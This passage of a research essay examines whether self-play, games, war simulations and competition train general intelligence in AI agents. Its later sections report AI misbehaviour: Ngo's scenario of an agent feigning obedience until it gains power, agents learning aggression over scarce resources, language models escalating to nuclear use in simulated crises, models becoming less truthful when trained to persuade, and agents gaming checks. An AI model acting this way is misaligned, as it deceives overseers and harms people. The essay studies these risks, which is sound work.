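The model plays each chosen version five times at each training step. For any one game, *r* is the average result of the other *n* = 4 games from the same seat, and *m* is a prediction based on the rules, the board size and the seat. If *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, then *b* = 0.3. To calculate a move's advantage, the program subtracts *b* and half of the estimated value of the current position from the game's result, which is 1 for a win. A move in a won game therefore gets more credit if it was made from a bad position. With *b* = 0.3, its advantage is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5 from a position worth 0.4,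 and 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 from a position worth −0.4.

Before self-play, the model imitated games that Qwen3-32B, a larger model, had played against itself. Li and colleagues also trained comparison models on Qwen3-32B's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. They tested all the models on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of changing situations.

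| Model | Before training | After imitating non-game reasoning | After imitating the new collection of games | After imitating those games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points from the whole procedure. It would have gained 15.3 from imitating the teacher on problems unrelated to games. Imitating it on games instead added another 1.7, and self-play, the only stage in which the model learned from playing an opponent, added the last 2.4.

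The 2.4-point gain may be slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues selected the self-play result from several saved versions of the model but took the imitation result from the final version. The gain also depended on their new way of calculating the advantage. With SPIRAL's running average, self-play on the same games raised the score only from 62.5% to 62.7%. For GLM-4-9B, the better method gained 0.3 points. Mistral-Nemo scored highest after imitating non-game reasoning, and neither the games nor self-play brought it close to that score.

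Surprisingly, after imitation training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged higher on mathematics when it had imitated reasoning about games (45.7%) than when it had imitated non-game reasoning (40.6%), even though competition mathematics made up 43% of the non-game data and none of the game data. Li and colleagues suggest that the new betting and trading games helped because players do a lot of arithmetic to score their cards and goods. This is evidence that games can supply good practice material, but the student was copying a capable teacher's reasoning about games and didn't have to discover it through competition.

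Adding more families of games helped more than adding more recorded games. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average rose from 59.1% with four families to 63.5% with 23. With all 29 families, the benefit of more recordings levelled off after about 1,000. The XLand results had suggested the same pattern.

Self-play improved playing strength only slightly. On game versions kept out of training, the imitation model won 39.7% of its best-of-three series against an ordinary instruction-following Qwen model of the same size, and 42.5% after self-play.

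### Answer format and hidden abilities

A base model that is able to solve a problem can still fail a test because its output rambles, never reaches an answer, or puts the answer where the marking program can't find it. Some of the gain from training on games probably comes from correcting these faults.

Before training, SPIRAL's games lasted an average of 1.7 moves. Winning at noughts and crosses takes at least five moves, so many games must have ended because a player gave an invalid move. Against Gemini, the untrained model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a program choosing moves at random won 24.5%. The model first had to learn to play at all, and learning to give a clear, valid answer would help on almost any test.

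MARSHAL's results on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, offer a similar clue. The original Qwen3-4B scored 39.8% when working alone. Training on the three games raised this to 52.0%, which accounts for most of the improvement in its average over seven tests. But the original model, with no game training, scored 80.7% on the same problems inside the debate system. It could probably already solve most of them, and something about the way it answered alone lowered its score, since debate is unlikely to have doubled its knowledge of algebra.

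Format can't explain everything, because the models that trained against fixed opponents also had to learn to give valid moves, and their test scores fell. Li and colleagues tested the format explanation by removing the teacher's reasoning from the recorded games, leaving only the moves. Qwen3-4B-Base's score then fell from 45.5% to 28.8%, because it learned to answer without reasoning first. This shows that copying bare answers does harm, but it doesn't measure the benefit of learning to finish a line of reasoning with a readable answer, which the successful models may also have learned.

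A related objection is that training may only bring out abilities the model already has. SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 30.6% to 40.1% on graduate-level science questions. A model can't learn chemistry by playing noughts and crosses, so it must already have had the necessary knowledge. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when rewarded at random, while other families of models mostly didn't. If random rewards can bring out a Qwen model's existing habits, a better score after self-play doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the games.

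Liu and colleagues considered this explanation. When they trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, the model collapsed instead of improving. Training against fixed opponents also failed, which counts against the idea that any source of reward would do. Octothinker's gain of 8.0 points counts against it too, because Octothinker isn't a Qwen model, although its developers had prepared it to respond well to reinforcement learning. But a random opponent isn't the same as a random reward, because good moves still win more often. A closer test would keep the self-play games and decide each winner by tossing a coin.

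Bringing out an ability a model already has can still be valuable. A model that knows chemistry but answers carelessly is less useful than one that checks each possibility. But this is a much smaller achievement than creating intelligence through competition, and the gains should stop once the model makes good use of what it knows. The small gains for models that already had reasoning or instruction training are consistent with this limit.

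These results may also not hold for larger models. The models in these experiments had between four and about twelve billion parameters, and the strongest is far weaker than today's leading systems. Larger models might learn more from complicated games because they understand them better, or they might gain almost nothing because their earlier training has already taught them the same habits.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of having an opponent. A suitable comparison would replace each game with a single-player puzzle of similar difficulty and give the model the same amount of practice. Liu and colleagues cite research by Yunfei Xie and others in which training on single-player visual games also improved mathematical reasoning. If puzzles work as well as contests, the benefit comes from practising step-by-step reasoning, and playing an opponent is just one convenient way to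 generate problems.

### Learning from human text instead

Every model in these experiments had learned to predict human text before it played any games. Qwen3-4B-Base could already solve 73.4% of MATH500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. This earlier training on text is the basis for the largest objection to competition as a route to general intelligence. Today's general-purpose systems were developed from text prediction, while programs built around self-play, such as AlphaStar and KataGo, are specialized.

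In text prediction, a model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training increases the probability of the word that came next. The task is simple, but the text is extremely varied. Continuing a recipe, a legal judgment and a proof requires different knowledge, and nobody has to design a separate environment for each. Common phrases are easy to learn, while words that depend on a long argument or an unfamiliar fact remain hard for much longer, so the model still has difficult problems to learn from as it improves, without needing an opponent.

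Supporters of the social theory can reply that human text is a record of social life. It contains bargains, quarrels, court cases, and lies and how they were discovered. Mathematicians write proofs partly to convince colleagues who are looking for mistakes. Even a simple story can require a reader to keep track of what its characters believe. If Anna puts a key in a drawer and Ben moves it while she is away, the next sentence will probably have Anna looking in the drawer. A model that learns alone from such text is still learning from the results of many interactions between people.

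This reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that social life helped to produce human intelligence, but it gives much less support to the claim that machines need to compete. A student can learn calculus from a textbook without joining Newton and Leibniz's dispute over who invented it. If a model can likewise acquire the results of human rivalry and cooperation by reading about them, it doesn't need to go through either, and text prediction looks like the cultural intelligence hypothesis applied to machines.

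Competition could still matter for future progress. The supply of human writing is limited, and most of it records what somebody already knew. Self-play can go beyond what people know, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. It also creates practice material from computing power alone, which is what attracted Sutskever to it. A text-trained model starts with the long cultural memory that Leibo and colleagues thought other animals lacked, so self-play might achieve more with it than with an agent that starts from scratch.

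Language models can also go beyond text without self-play. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 improved their reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Of these papers, SPIRAL comes closest to directly testing whether competition adds anything to that method. It scored 44.5%, against 46.0% for ordinary mathematics training, but the comparison covers one small model on tests that mostly measure mathematics.

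A better experiment would take three copies of one text-trained model and train them with equal computing power, one on problems with checkable answers, one on single-player puzzles and one on games against an improving opponent. It would continue each kind of training until it stopped helping, then test the models on tasks unlike any of the three. The case for competition would be strong if the model trained against opponents kept improving after the others had stopped.

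## Core War, EVE Online and military simulations: the case for war

The language models that trained on text games mostly played very small ones, such as noughts and crosses and three-card poker. An advocate of competitive training could argue that these games are too simple to teach general skills, and that researchers should use war, the most demanding contest people have. War combines difficulties that most games offer one at a time. The evidence so far comes from much smaller versions of it, including fights between programs over a computer's memory and battles in the simulators armies use for planning.

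### What war demands of an agent

Kott and Stump (2019) describe these difficulties in detail in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*. Kott and Stump, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, expect future armies to use huge numbers of sensors, robots and software agents alongside soldiers. All of these would face an enemy that plans to deceive and defeat them, which is harder to deal with than a merely dangerous environment. Unlike a flood, an enemy looks for the weakest part of the wall. It can also jam radio links, feed sensors misleading information and plant malware on friendly machines.

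An agent in this position has to learn from a few examples, some of which the enemy may have faked. It can't rely on fixed assumptions about the other machines it meets, because they come from many manufacturers and behave differently. Kott and Stump therefore think training should mainly teach an agent to learn quickly in new surroundings, an ability that comes close to general intelligence.

Agents also have to cooperate with their own side, even when the enemy has cut them off from it. Kott and Stump describe a software agent that guards the computer in a military vehicle. The agent hunts for enemy malware while hiding from it, and may have nobody to ask before deleting a suspicious program. Deleting the wrong one could disable the vehicle, so it must weigh that risk against the damage the malware could do.

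This supports the claim that fighting requires more intelligence than the AI of 2019 had. Kott and Stump suggest that realistic simulations may help to train both soldiers and machines, but they don't claim that war would produce general intelligence. A task that requires a skill can be a poor way to learn it, as landing an airliner in a storm would be for a student pilot.

Like OpenAI in the same year, Moulin-Frier, Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues (2017) argue in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control* that agents competing for limited resources keep forcing one another to adapt. Moulin-Frier and colleagues call this a "cognitive arms race" and consider it a key driving force towards machine general intelligence. Their example is predators and prey rather than armies. They are particularly interested in wolf packs, because wolves cooperate with one another while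 competing with the animals they hunt. They propose simulating such a race as a first step but report no results from one.

A third part of the argument is that agents practising in simulations make their own data, while the supply of text is limited. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Might Train Itself*, Noever, McKee and Regian (2025) cite an estimate that developers have already trained leading models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good text, and that the public web could supply only 25 to 30 trillion. They presented the paper at a military training conference, but mention soldiers' war games only in passing, as one way people learn through practice.

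Together, these ideas make a reasonable case for war as a training environment. A capable enemy attacks whatever an agent does worst, so weaknesses don't stay hidden for long. Deception forces the agent to judge which information to trust. Troops need fuel and food, so fighting well requires planning far ahead. Each side also has to hold together allies whose interests differ. Since no single skill is enough, an agent that keeps winning must become generally capable.

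None of these sources defends the whole argument. Its last step is the weakest, because an agent could meet many different demands with separate tricks that are not useful anywhere else.

### How Core War works

A recent experiment with Core War helps to test that last step. In this programming game from 1984, players write short programs called *warriors* that try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors start at random positions and take turns executing one instruction each.

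Instructions and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code, or its own. The basic weapon is an instruction called DAT, which stops any process that tries to execute it. Some warriors scatter DATs through memory. Others copy themselves to many places, or search for their opponent before attacking. A warrior can also split into several processes, and its opponent then has to stop them all.

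In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve new Core War warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their competitors. The hypothesis is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Warriors earn points for surviving. In a battle of *N* warriors lasting *T* steps, those still alive at each step split *N*/*T* points equally. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one crashes the other after 20,000. Each earns 0.25 points while both are alive. The survivor then earns all 1.5 points from the remaining 60,000 steps and wins by 1.75 to 0.25. Eliminating the others early therefore earns a warrior more points than surviving alongside them.

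The method has three steps:

1. Start with a single warrior.
2. Search for a new warrior that scores as many points as possible in battle with all the earlier ones.
3. Add it to the list, leave the older warriors unchanged and search again.

This resembles fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against a mixture of its past versions. The search in the second step keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, receives a randomly chosen warrior from the grid and a short manual for the programming language, then rewrites the warrior to try to improve it. The new version takes over a cell only if it beats the warrior already there, so a program with an unusual style can survive without being the best overall. When Kumar and colleagues removed the grid, the search produced worse warriors, especially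 in later rounds. As in AlphaStar's league, researchers had to protect variety that competition alone would have eliminated.

GPT-4.1 mini did not learn during the experiment, because its weights stayed fixed and it received no feedback on how its changes to the warriors performed. Only the warriors improved, and each is a program of at most 100 instructions.

### What the evolved programs learned

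Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, evolving a separate program to beat each one. Together, these programs beat 89.1% of the human warriors and beat or tied with 283 of them, or 96.3%. On average, though, a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human warriors, or about 82. That was still a large improvement on GPT-4.1 mini's first attempts, which beat 1.7% on average.

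These specialists meet many demands with many tricks. A system that had to replace all its specialists whenever its opponent changed would not be very intelligent.

The many-round experiment produced broader skill. Kumar and colleagues started 96 separate runs from different human-written warriors and tested the champion of each round against 317 human-written programs. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these programs, but Kumar and colleagues show the rise only in a graph and don't state its size. One warrior beat 80.1% of the human-written programs and beat or tied with 84.5%, about three times the average for the specialists. They picked this warrior to show how strong the programs can be, so its results don't show what a typical run achieves.

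*Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's public summary of its work with MIT, presents this as a way to get robust programs without optimizing directly against a large set of human-written ones. The result supports the claim that programs improve more against a changing opponent than a fixed one, but a run of many rounds also gives them more chances to improve. A better comparison would use the same effort to breed warriors against a fixed but varied group of opponents. If those warriors did just as well, the benefit would come from variety, as the XLand results suggested, rather than from an arms race.

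Training against earlier champions also reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three warriors that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Runs that trained each new warrior against up to ten earlier champions had 77% fewer of these groups than runs that used only the latest champion.

Over many rounds, champions from different runs also came to perform more alike against the human programs, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The best programs in the grid tended to start many processes and use little of the memory. Since the same language model wrote all the changes, some of the similarity may come from the kinds of changes it tends to write. Repeating the experiment with a different model would help check this.

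The champions also changed less from round to round, partly because of the method, in which the newest champion is one of two opponents early on but only one of ten later. The growing similarity between separate runs is better evidence that the game favours a particular style. Both trends were gradual, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The arms race continued, but each further change took much more effort than the last. This slowing progress falls well short of Sutskever's early hope for intelligence that grows without bound.

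Core War's rules would allow a warrior to carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. But a warrior that could prove theorems would gain nothing unless the proofs helped it crash other programs. The human opponents test skill only within Core War, so the experiment provides no evidence that the skill transfers to other tasks.

### DeepMind's plan for EVE Online

Google DeepMind plans to study agents in a far larger world, the space game EVE Online. It announced a research partnership with the game's developer, Fenris Creations, in 2026. EVE Online opened in 2003, and thousands of players share its single universe. They mine, manufacture and trade across thousands of star systems, and form alliances that negotiate and fight with one another.

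Moufarek and Bolton think EVE Online demands abilities that current AI lacks. An agent would need to keep learning new skills without losing old ones, and remember far more than a language model can process at once. It would also have to plan over weeks, months or years, and deal with large numbers of other agents through trade, negotiation and conflict. EVE Online includes the long-term planning, logistics and alliances that Core War leaves out.

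DeepMind's research begins with an offline copy of EVE Online. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change, so agents have to adapt. DeepMind says it would consider putting agents into the live versions of EVE Online only once their abilities are mature.

The August 2026 announcement reports no results from the offline copy. The partnership had produced a help system for new players, in which Google's Gemini model draws on real questions and answers from the game. This system provides little evidence about training through competition, because answering questions doesn't require beating an opponent.

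The offline copy also lacks the thousands of people whose plans and grudges make EVE's politics difficult, so DeepMind will have to replace them with something. Copies of one agent might settle on private conventions that fail with outsiders, as agents did in Melting Pot. Language models would be more varied, but they would already know about diplomacy from human writing, so any skill they showed might come mostly from that writing rather than from the game.

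### What military simulators have trained

Armies have practical reasons to train agents on simulated battles, whether or not the agents learn anything more general. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes training "artificial commanders" for an attack called TigerClaw. A Blue force has to cross a dry river valley, defeat a Red force and capture certain places.

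Their first version adapted StarCraft II, replacing its science-fiction units with rough equivalents of tanks, infantry and artillery. The commander gained 10 points for each Red unit it destroyed and for crossing the valley, and lost 10 for each Blue unit destroyed and for retreating. After training against the game's built-in opponent, the commander scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units. But the human played only ten battles, so this is weak evidence that the commander was better than people in general.

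For the second version, Goecks and colleagues used OpSim, a military planning simulator. The commander trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours. Compared with a commander that followed rules written by military experts, it cut Blue's average losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by fighting only with tanks and armoured infantry and keeping more vulnerable units away from the enemy.

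That plan is sensible, but Goecks and colleagues trained and tested both commanders only on TigerClaw, so the results don't show that either could handle a different battle, let alone a different kind of task. They recommend varying the terrain and forces during training, but say how much variation an agent needs is still an open question.

Training on narrower military skills has produced more striking results. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated F-16 dogfights. Goecks and colleagues suggest that such an agent could do the precise flying while a human handles strategy. That division is useful, but it leaves the broader thinking to the human.

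Larger battles are harder to learn because each extra unit multiplies the possible situations and orders. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) reported that no AI agent had yet been shown to outperform people generally at war games. Black and Darken used Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulator that scores a side on kills, losses and the urban areas it holds. In their design, a commander sets goals for managers, managers set goals for operators, and each operator moves one unit.

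Black and Darken also built an agent that chooses among several ready-made ways of playing. Before each move, it predicts the final score under each and follows the most promising. The agent did 62.6% better than the best single way of playing. The improvement is large, but it came from choosing well among specialists, using predictions learned from games in the same simulator.

Military interest in this work has continued. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes Ghostplay, a German project that simulates air defence and attacks on air defences, as well as an earlier programme that used commercial games to train AI to exploit strategic flaws. It warns that people may be unable to understand the strategies such systems learn from millions of simulated games, especially when many machines act as a swarm.

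### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes crises between two fictional nuclear powers over scarce resources, disputed territory or a weakening alliance. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Gemini model repeatedly used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in nearly all the simulations. Claude won most often, with a 67% win rate.

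Payne's study follows several earlier ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had language models act as nations and scored how far their actions escalated each crisis over time, which allowed them to compare models across conflicts. Another group had models replay past wars, including both world wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* instead uses realistic decisions in places where future wars might start, because a model's behaviour in an invented or historical conflict may be a poor guide to what it would advise in a real one.

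These studies are good reasons to be cautious about taking military advice from a language model, but they don't show what a model would learn from war. Rivera and colleagues used off-the-shelf models, and Payne tested leading general-purpose models. The models' choices may reflect the many histories, novels and strategy books they were trained on, or the fact that nobody dies in a simulation.

The results suggest a problem with training on such games. A simulated nuclear strike has only the consequences the designers give it. If strikes help a model win, reinforcement learning will make them more common, even if the same choice would be disastrous outside the game.

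### What simulated wars leave out

War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes two problems with using war games in class. A game can become so abstract that it no longer resembles reality, and its rules can take up so much attention that students learn little else. A few of the college's seminars tried a simpler exercise in which language models helped judge the results of students' decisions. Such an umpire can allow ideas that the rules don't cover, which would also help with training agents. But the agents might learn to persuade the umpire instead of making good plans.

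Agents also tend to find gaps between the simulation and reality. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found armoured vehicles crossing terrain that was supposed to be impassable. They see this as a useful way to find faults in a simulator. Kumar and colleagues likewise had to protect their Core War program from warriors that produced astronomically large numbers. Goecks and colleagues also cite Walsh and others, who compared ten games with ten military planning tasks and concluded that the real tasks were very different from many of the games, mostly because games have fixed, clear rules for agents to exploit.

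The scoring matters just as much. In TigerClaw, a commander that sacrifices four units to destroy five enemy units gains 10 points, however important the lost units were. OpSim deducted 1 point for each friendly unit lost and, at every step, 0.01 points for each kilometre left to the goal. Five steps spent 20 kilometres from the goal therefore lowered the score as much as losing a unit. Goecks and colleagues report that their commanders were willing to sacrifice units for a higher final score, and that it is hard to balance penalties for losses against the other goals.

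Many reinforcement-learning methods also value later rewards less than immediate ones. If a reward loses 1% of its value per step, 10 points are worth about 3.7 after 100 steps and less than a thousandth of a point after 1,000. An agent trained this way has almost no reason to make the long plans that are supposed to be one of war's advantages. According to Goecks and colleagues, Boron and Darken found that changing this discount made their agents follow different principles of war. Even in the same battle, the agents' tactics depended partly on the researchers' choice of discount.

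These problems make it hard to reproduce what seems most distinctive about war. A real enemy can attack anything, including the other side's supplies, its allies' loyalty or its belief that it is winning, and no referee rules these attacks out. In a simulator, agents can use only the attacks that the designers programmed or failed to prevent, and if there are only a few of these, the simulated war is much closer to chess.

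Cyber conflict may be the best exception. Agents can attack and defend real software inside an isolated network, where programs have the same flaws they would have outside it. Noever and colleagues built a simple contest in which one agent puts bugs into short programs and another tries to repair them. Success in such a contest is useful because people need software with fewer bugs. But on simple programs, the repairing agent eventually caught almost every bug, leaving the other agent with only very subtle ones. Noever and colleagues propose using longer programs and new programming features when this happens, so people would still have to supply new problems once the agents exhausted the old ones.

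### Opponents that choose at random

Some theories of social intelligence depend on opponents competing to predict each other. If one side works out what the other is about to do, the other has to learn to predict that prediction, and so on. A player can often escape this contest by choosing at random.

In matching pennies, which has the same structure as a penalty kick, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the choices match and loses one if they differ. If the second player tosses a fair coin every time, the first averages zero whatever it chooses. A brilliant first player therefore does no better than a beginner, and neither gains anything by studying the opponent.

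Real opponents may be only partly random. Suppose the second player tosses a coin in a fraction *r* of rounds and repeats its previous choice in the rest. A first player that has noticed this habit always matches the previous choice. It wins all the predictable rounds and half the random ones, so it averages 1 − *r* pennies per round. If *r* = 0.9, the first player earns only a tenth of a penny per round, even though it understands the habit perfectly.

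The same reasoning applies to choices in war, but leaves more room for intelligence than matching pennies suggests. Say a convoy can deliver 10 tonnes of supplies by a good road or 6 tonnes by a bad one. The enemy can ambush only one road, and an ambushed convoy delivers nothing. If the convoy takes the good road with probability *p*, it delivers an average of 6(1 − *p*) tonnes when the enemy waits on the good road and 10*p* tonnes when the enemy waits on the bad one. These are equal when *p* = 3/8, and the convoy then delivers 3.75 tonnes on average wherever the enemy waits.

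The enemy can't lower that average by getting better at predicting the convoy's route. But the convoy's planners could raise it by finding a third road that can also carry 6 tonnes. If the convoy takes the good road 3 times in 13 and each of the others 5 times in 13, it delivers an average of 60/13, or about 4.6 tonnes, whichever road the enemy chooses. The enemy could respond by building a second ambush team or finding a way to watch all three roads.

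An opponent can randomize its choices to limit how much an agent gains by outguessing it, but the agent can still gain by finding new options. That limit weakens the argument that war would train agents to understand other minds. It has less effect on the argument about logistics and invention, but those skills are also the easiest to practise without a war.

### Whether trade, science or sport would do

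Most of the pressures in the argument for war also exist in trade. Rival companies look for weaknesses in one another's products, hide their costs and plan supplies years ahead, and people inside each company have to cooperate despite competing for promotion. Noever and colleagues' route-planning task exercises logistical skill without an enemy, and they present it as equally relevant to military convoys and civilian deliveries. One agent proposes a route, another tries to improve it, and the route is scored on distance, time, fuel and risk.

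Trade may also be better training than war because it rewards knowing what others want, not only where they are weak. Traders still lie, but those known for cheating can lose future sales. An agent trained on repeated trade would therefore have some reason to be reliable, but only when others could find out what it had done.

Science lacks an opponent that changes its behaviour to deceive the scientist. A chemical reaction doesn't become harder to understand because somebody studies it. Other scientists supply some of the pressure instead, by looking for mistakes and racing for the same discovery. Science also seems less likely than any game to run out of problems, since answering one question usually raises others. And an agent that learns to do science has already learned something useful, so its usefulness depends less on whether skills carry over from a game.

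Sport offers teamwork, feints and opponents of similar ability, but its rules stay fixed and most matches are short. The simulated wrestlers and footballers learned impressive movements but showed little skill outside their contests. War is clearly a richer training environment than sport, though its advantage over trade or science is much less obvious.

EVE Online could provide a fair test of the case for war, because trade and alliances would continue if DeepMind switched off combat in its offline copy. Researchers could train one group of agents with combat and another without it, using the same starting model and amount of computing power, then give both groups unfamiliar work outside the game, such as organizing deliveries or finding errors in a program. If the agents trained without combat did just as well, that would refute the case for war, though not necessarily the broader case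 for competition.

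## Harmful habits learned from competition

Advocates of training on war hope that agents will carry planning and teamwork over to peaceful work, but the agents could also carry over lying, hoarding and attacking rivals. Cicero broke promises to other Diplomacy players, and language models in simulated crises often used nuclear weapons, but neither result shows what the same systems would do outside the game. Whether the side effects of competitive training are acceptable depends largely on whether such habits last.

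### Motives that the reward doesn't mention

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out this concern in 2020. He thought competition between agents in a rich simulation was a plausible route to general intelligence, mainly because something similar had worked in human evolution. If researchers rewarded simulated agents for gathering food, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form alliances in order to get more than their rivals. The researchers would want those skills and care little about the food. But the skills are hard to recognise and reward directly, so Ngo expected researchers to choose simple rewards that make agents compete, and to rely on the competition to produce the skills.

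Motives could develop in the same way. Gathering resources and building coalitions help an agent in almost any situation with rivals, so training would keep strengthening both, whatever the official reward was. Ngo's argument is about how an agent acquires its goals, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known argument starts with an agent that already has a goal, for which money or power would be useful.

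He compared training with human history. Evolution shaped people's mental abilities and drives over a very long time, and a person can now learn a job that evolution never selected for in only a few years. An agent with the right general skills would similarly need little extra training to do useful work. People could closely supervise this short training, but it might be too weak to change the agent's goals.

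Ngo's example is an agent that has learned to amass resources and then trains to be a chief executive, a job in which it mustn't hoard resources for itself. The agent could give up its old goal, or it could keep the goal and conclude that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thought the agent was more likely to keep the goal and feign obedience, because this takes only one new inference, while giving up the goal requires a short period of training to remove what a much longer period had reinforced.

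The comparison of inferences is the weakest step. It assumes an agent with stable goals that can reason about its own training. In 2020, Ngo wasn't sure it was useful to describe even GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, as having motivations. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that step. If both agents behave well during training, the company can't tell from their good behaviour which one it has hired.

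### Ngo's remedies

Ngo's first remedy was to teach obedience during the long competitive phase, before other motives become fixed. By obedience, he meant following the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. People, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulation, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so an agent that likes to hoard food might have to give it away. Ngo also suggested including commands that people wouldn't want anyone to follow in the real world, so that agents learn to put instructions above everything else.

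One commenter objected that an agent that already valued survival and resources might obey only because obedience brought it both. This is the chief executive problem at an earlier stage. Ngo agreed that it was a concern but thought the earlier timing would help, comparing the difference to starting a new task 20% of the way through training instead of 99%. Instructions in a simulation could also oppose the agent's earlier motives much more directly than a chief executive's work would.

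Another commenter pointed out that agents might obey because they expect to die if they don't, and would have no reason to obey once they leave the simulation. Rivals would also exploit obedience. An agent could climb a tree and shout "bring food" in imitation of the human voice, so the others would learn to distrust any instruction that didn't match the usual format exactly. And if a program judges obedience, agents may do only what the program checks. If the instruction is to jump and the program measures time off the ground, they may jump off cliffs.

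The second remedy was to move agents out of competition as they become more capable. Ngo ranked four kinds of training from safest and hardest to most dangerous and easiest: answering questions, limited tasks such as games, general tasks in large simulations, and competition with other agents. An agent would start with competition and work back towards answering questions. Ngo guessed that the safer kinds of training are hard mainly at the beginning, because an agent that is already intelligent explores more effectively and can learn from a wider range of tasks.

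This plan fails if the agent keeps its competitive motives when it moves, as the chief executive example predicts it will. Ngo suggested finding and removing the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals before the next stage, though he was very uncertain that the plan would work. A commenter doubted that even the last stage was safe, since a system that can write a good advertising slogan needs to understand human psychology and how to pursue profit.

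Developers of language models mostly train them on text first and on tasks or games afterwards. This order reduces the need for competition to get an agent started, but it also puts any competitive training near the end, leaving little time to correct what the agent learns from it.

The closest test of teaching good behaviour early comes from ordinary language-model training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that began safety training at different points while learning to predict text. With a standard method of generating answers, models that began 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest, and those that began at about 20% also stayed safest after further harmless training. With another method, models that began at the very start were the most robust. These results support Ngo's view that timing matters, but the models had no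 rivals, and the tests measured how safely they answered without examining why.

### Scarcity and aggression

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents can learn aggression without being rewarded for it. In its game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. Each apple grows back in the same place after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, and two hits temporarily remove the agent that was hit. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit.

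Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps, varying how quickly the apples returned and how long a hit kept a rival out of the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

For example, suppose one apple grows every four steps and two agents share the apples equally. An agent that removes its rival for 40 steps gets ten apples in that time instead of five. If aiming and firing takes six steps, the agent gives up less than one apple to do it. But if apples are so plentiful that each agent can pick one at every step, it gains nothing by removing its rival and gives up six apples.

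Whether more capable agents were more aggressive depended on the game. In Gathering, agents with larger networks attacked more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more if both were near the prey when one of them caught it. Larger networks made these agents cooperate more, because hunting together was the harder skill. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less in both games.

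These results support Ngo's claim that competition can teach agents things the reward doesn't specify, but they don't show that the agents acquired a lasting motive. Leibo and colleagues didn't retrain the aggressive agents in a world full of apples, so the agents may simply have learned what earned reward when apples were scarce.

Scarcity explains less of the harm done by language models, which bring habits from their earlier training. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) put models in a simulation where they could share resources fairly or exploit them in ways that harmed humans. Some models almost never did harm, while others committed up to 36 transgressions in a single simulation, even when resources were abundant. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also reports that agents' sharing and attacking varied by model.

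### Winning customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less truthful when trained to win over an audience. Two models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the second method, it also learned to predict what the audience would say about both messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. They then had GPT-4o check messages about products, candidates and stories that had been kept out of training. The table shows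 the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
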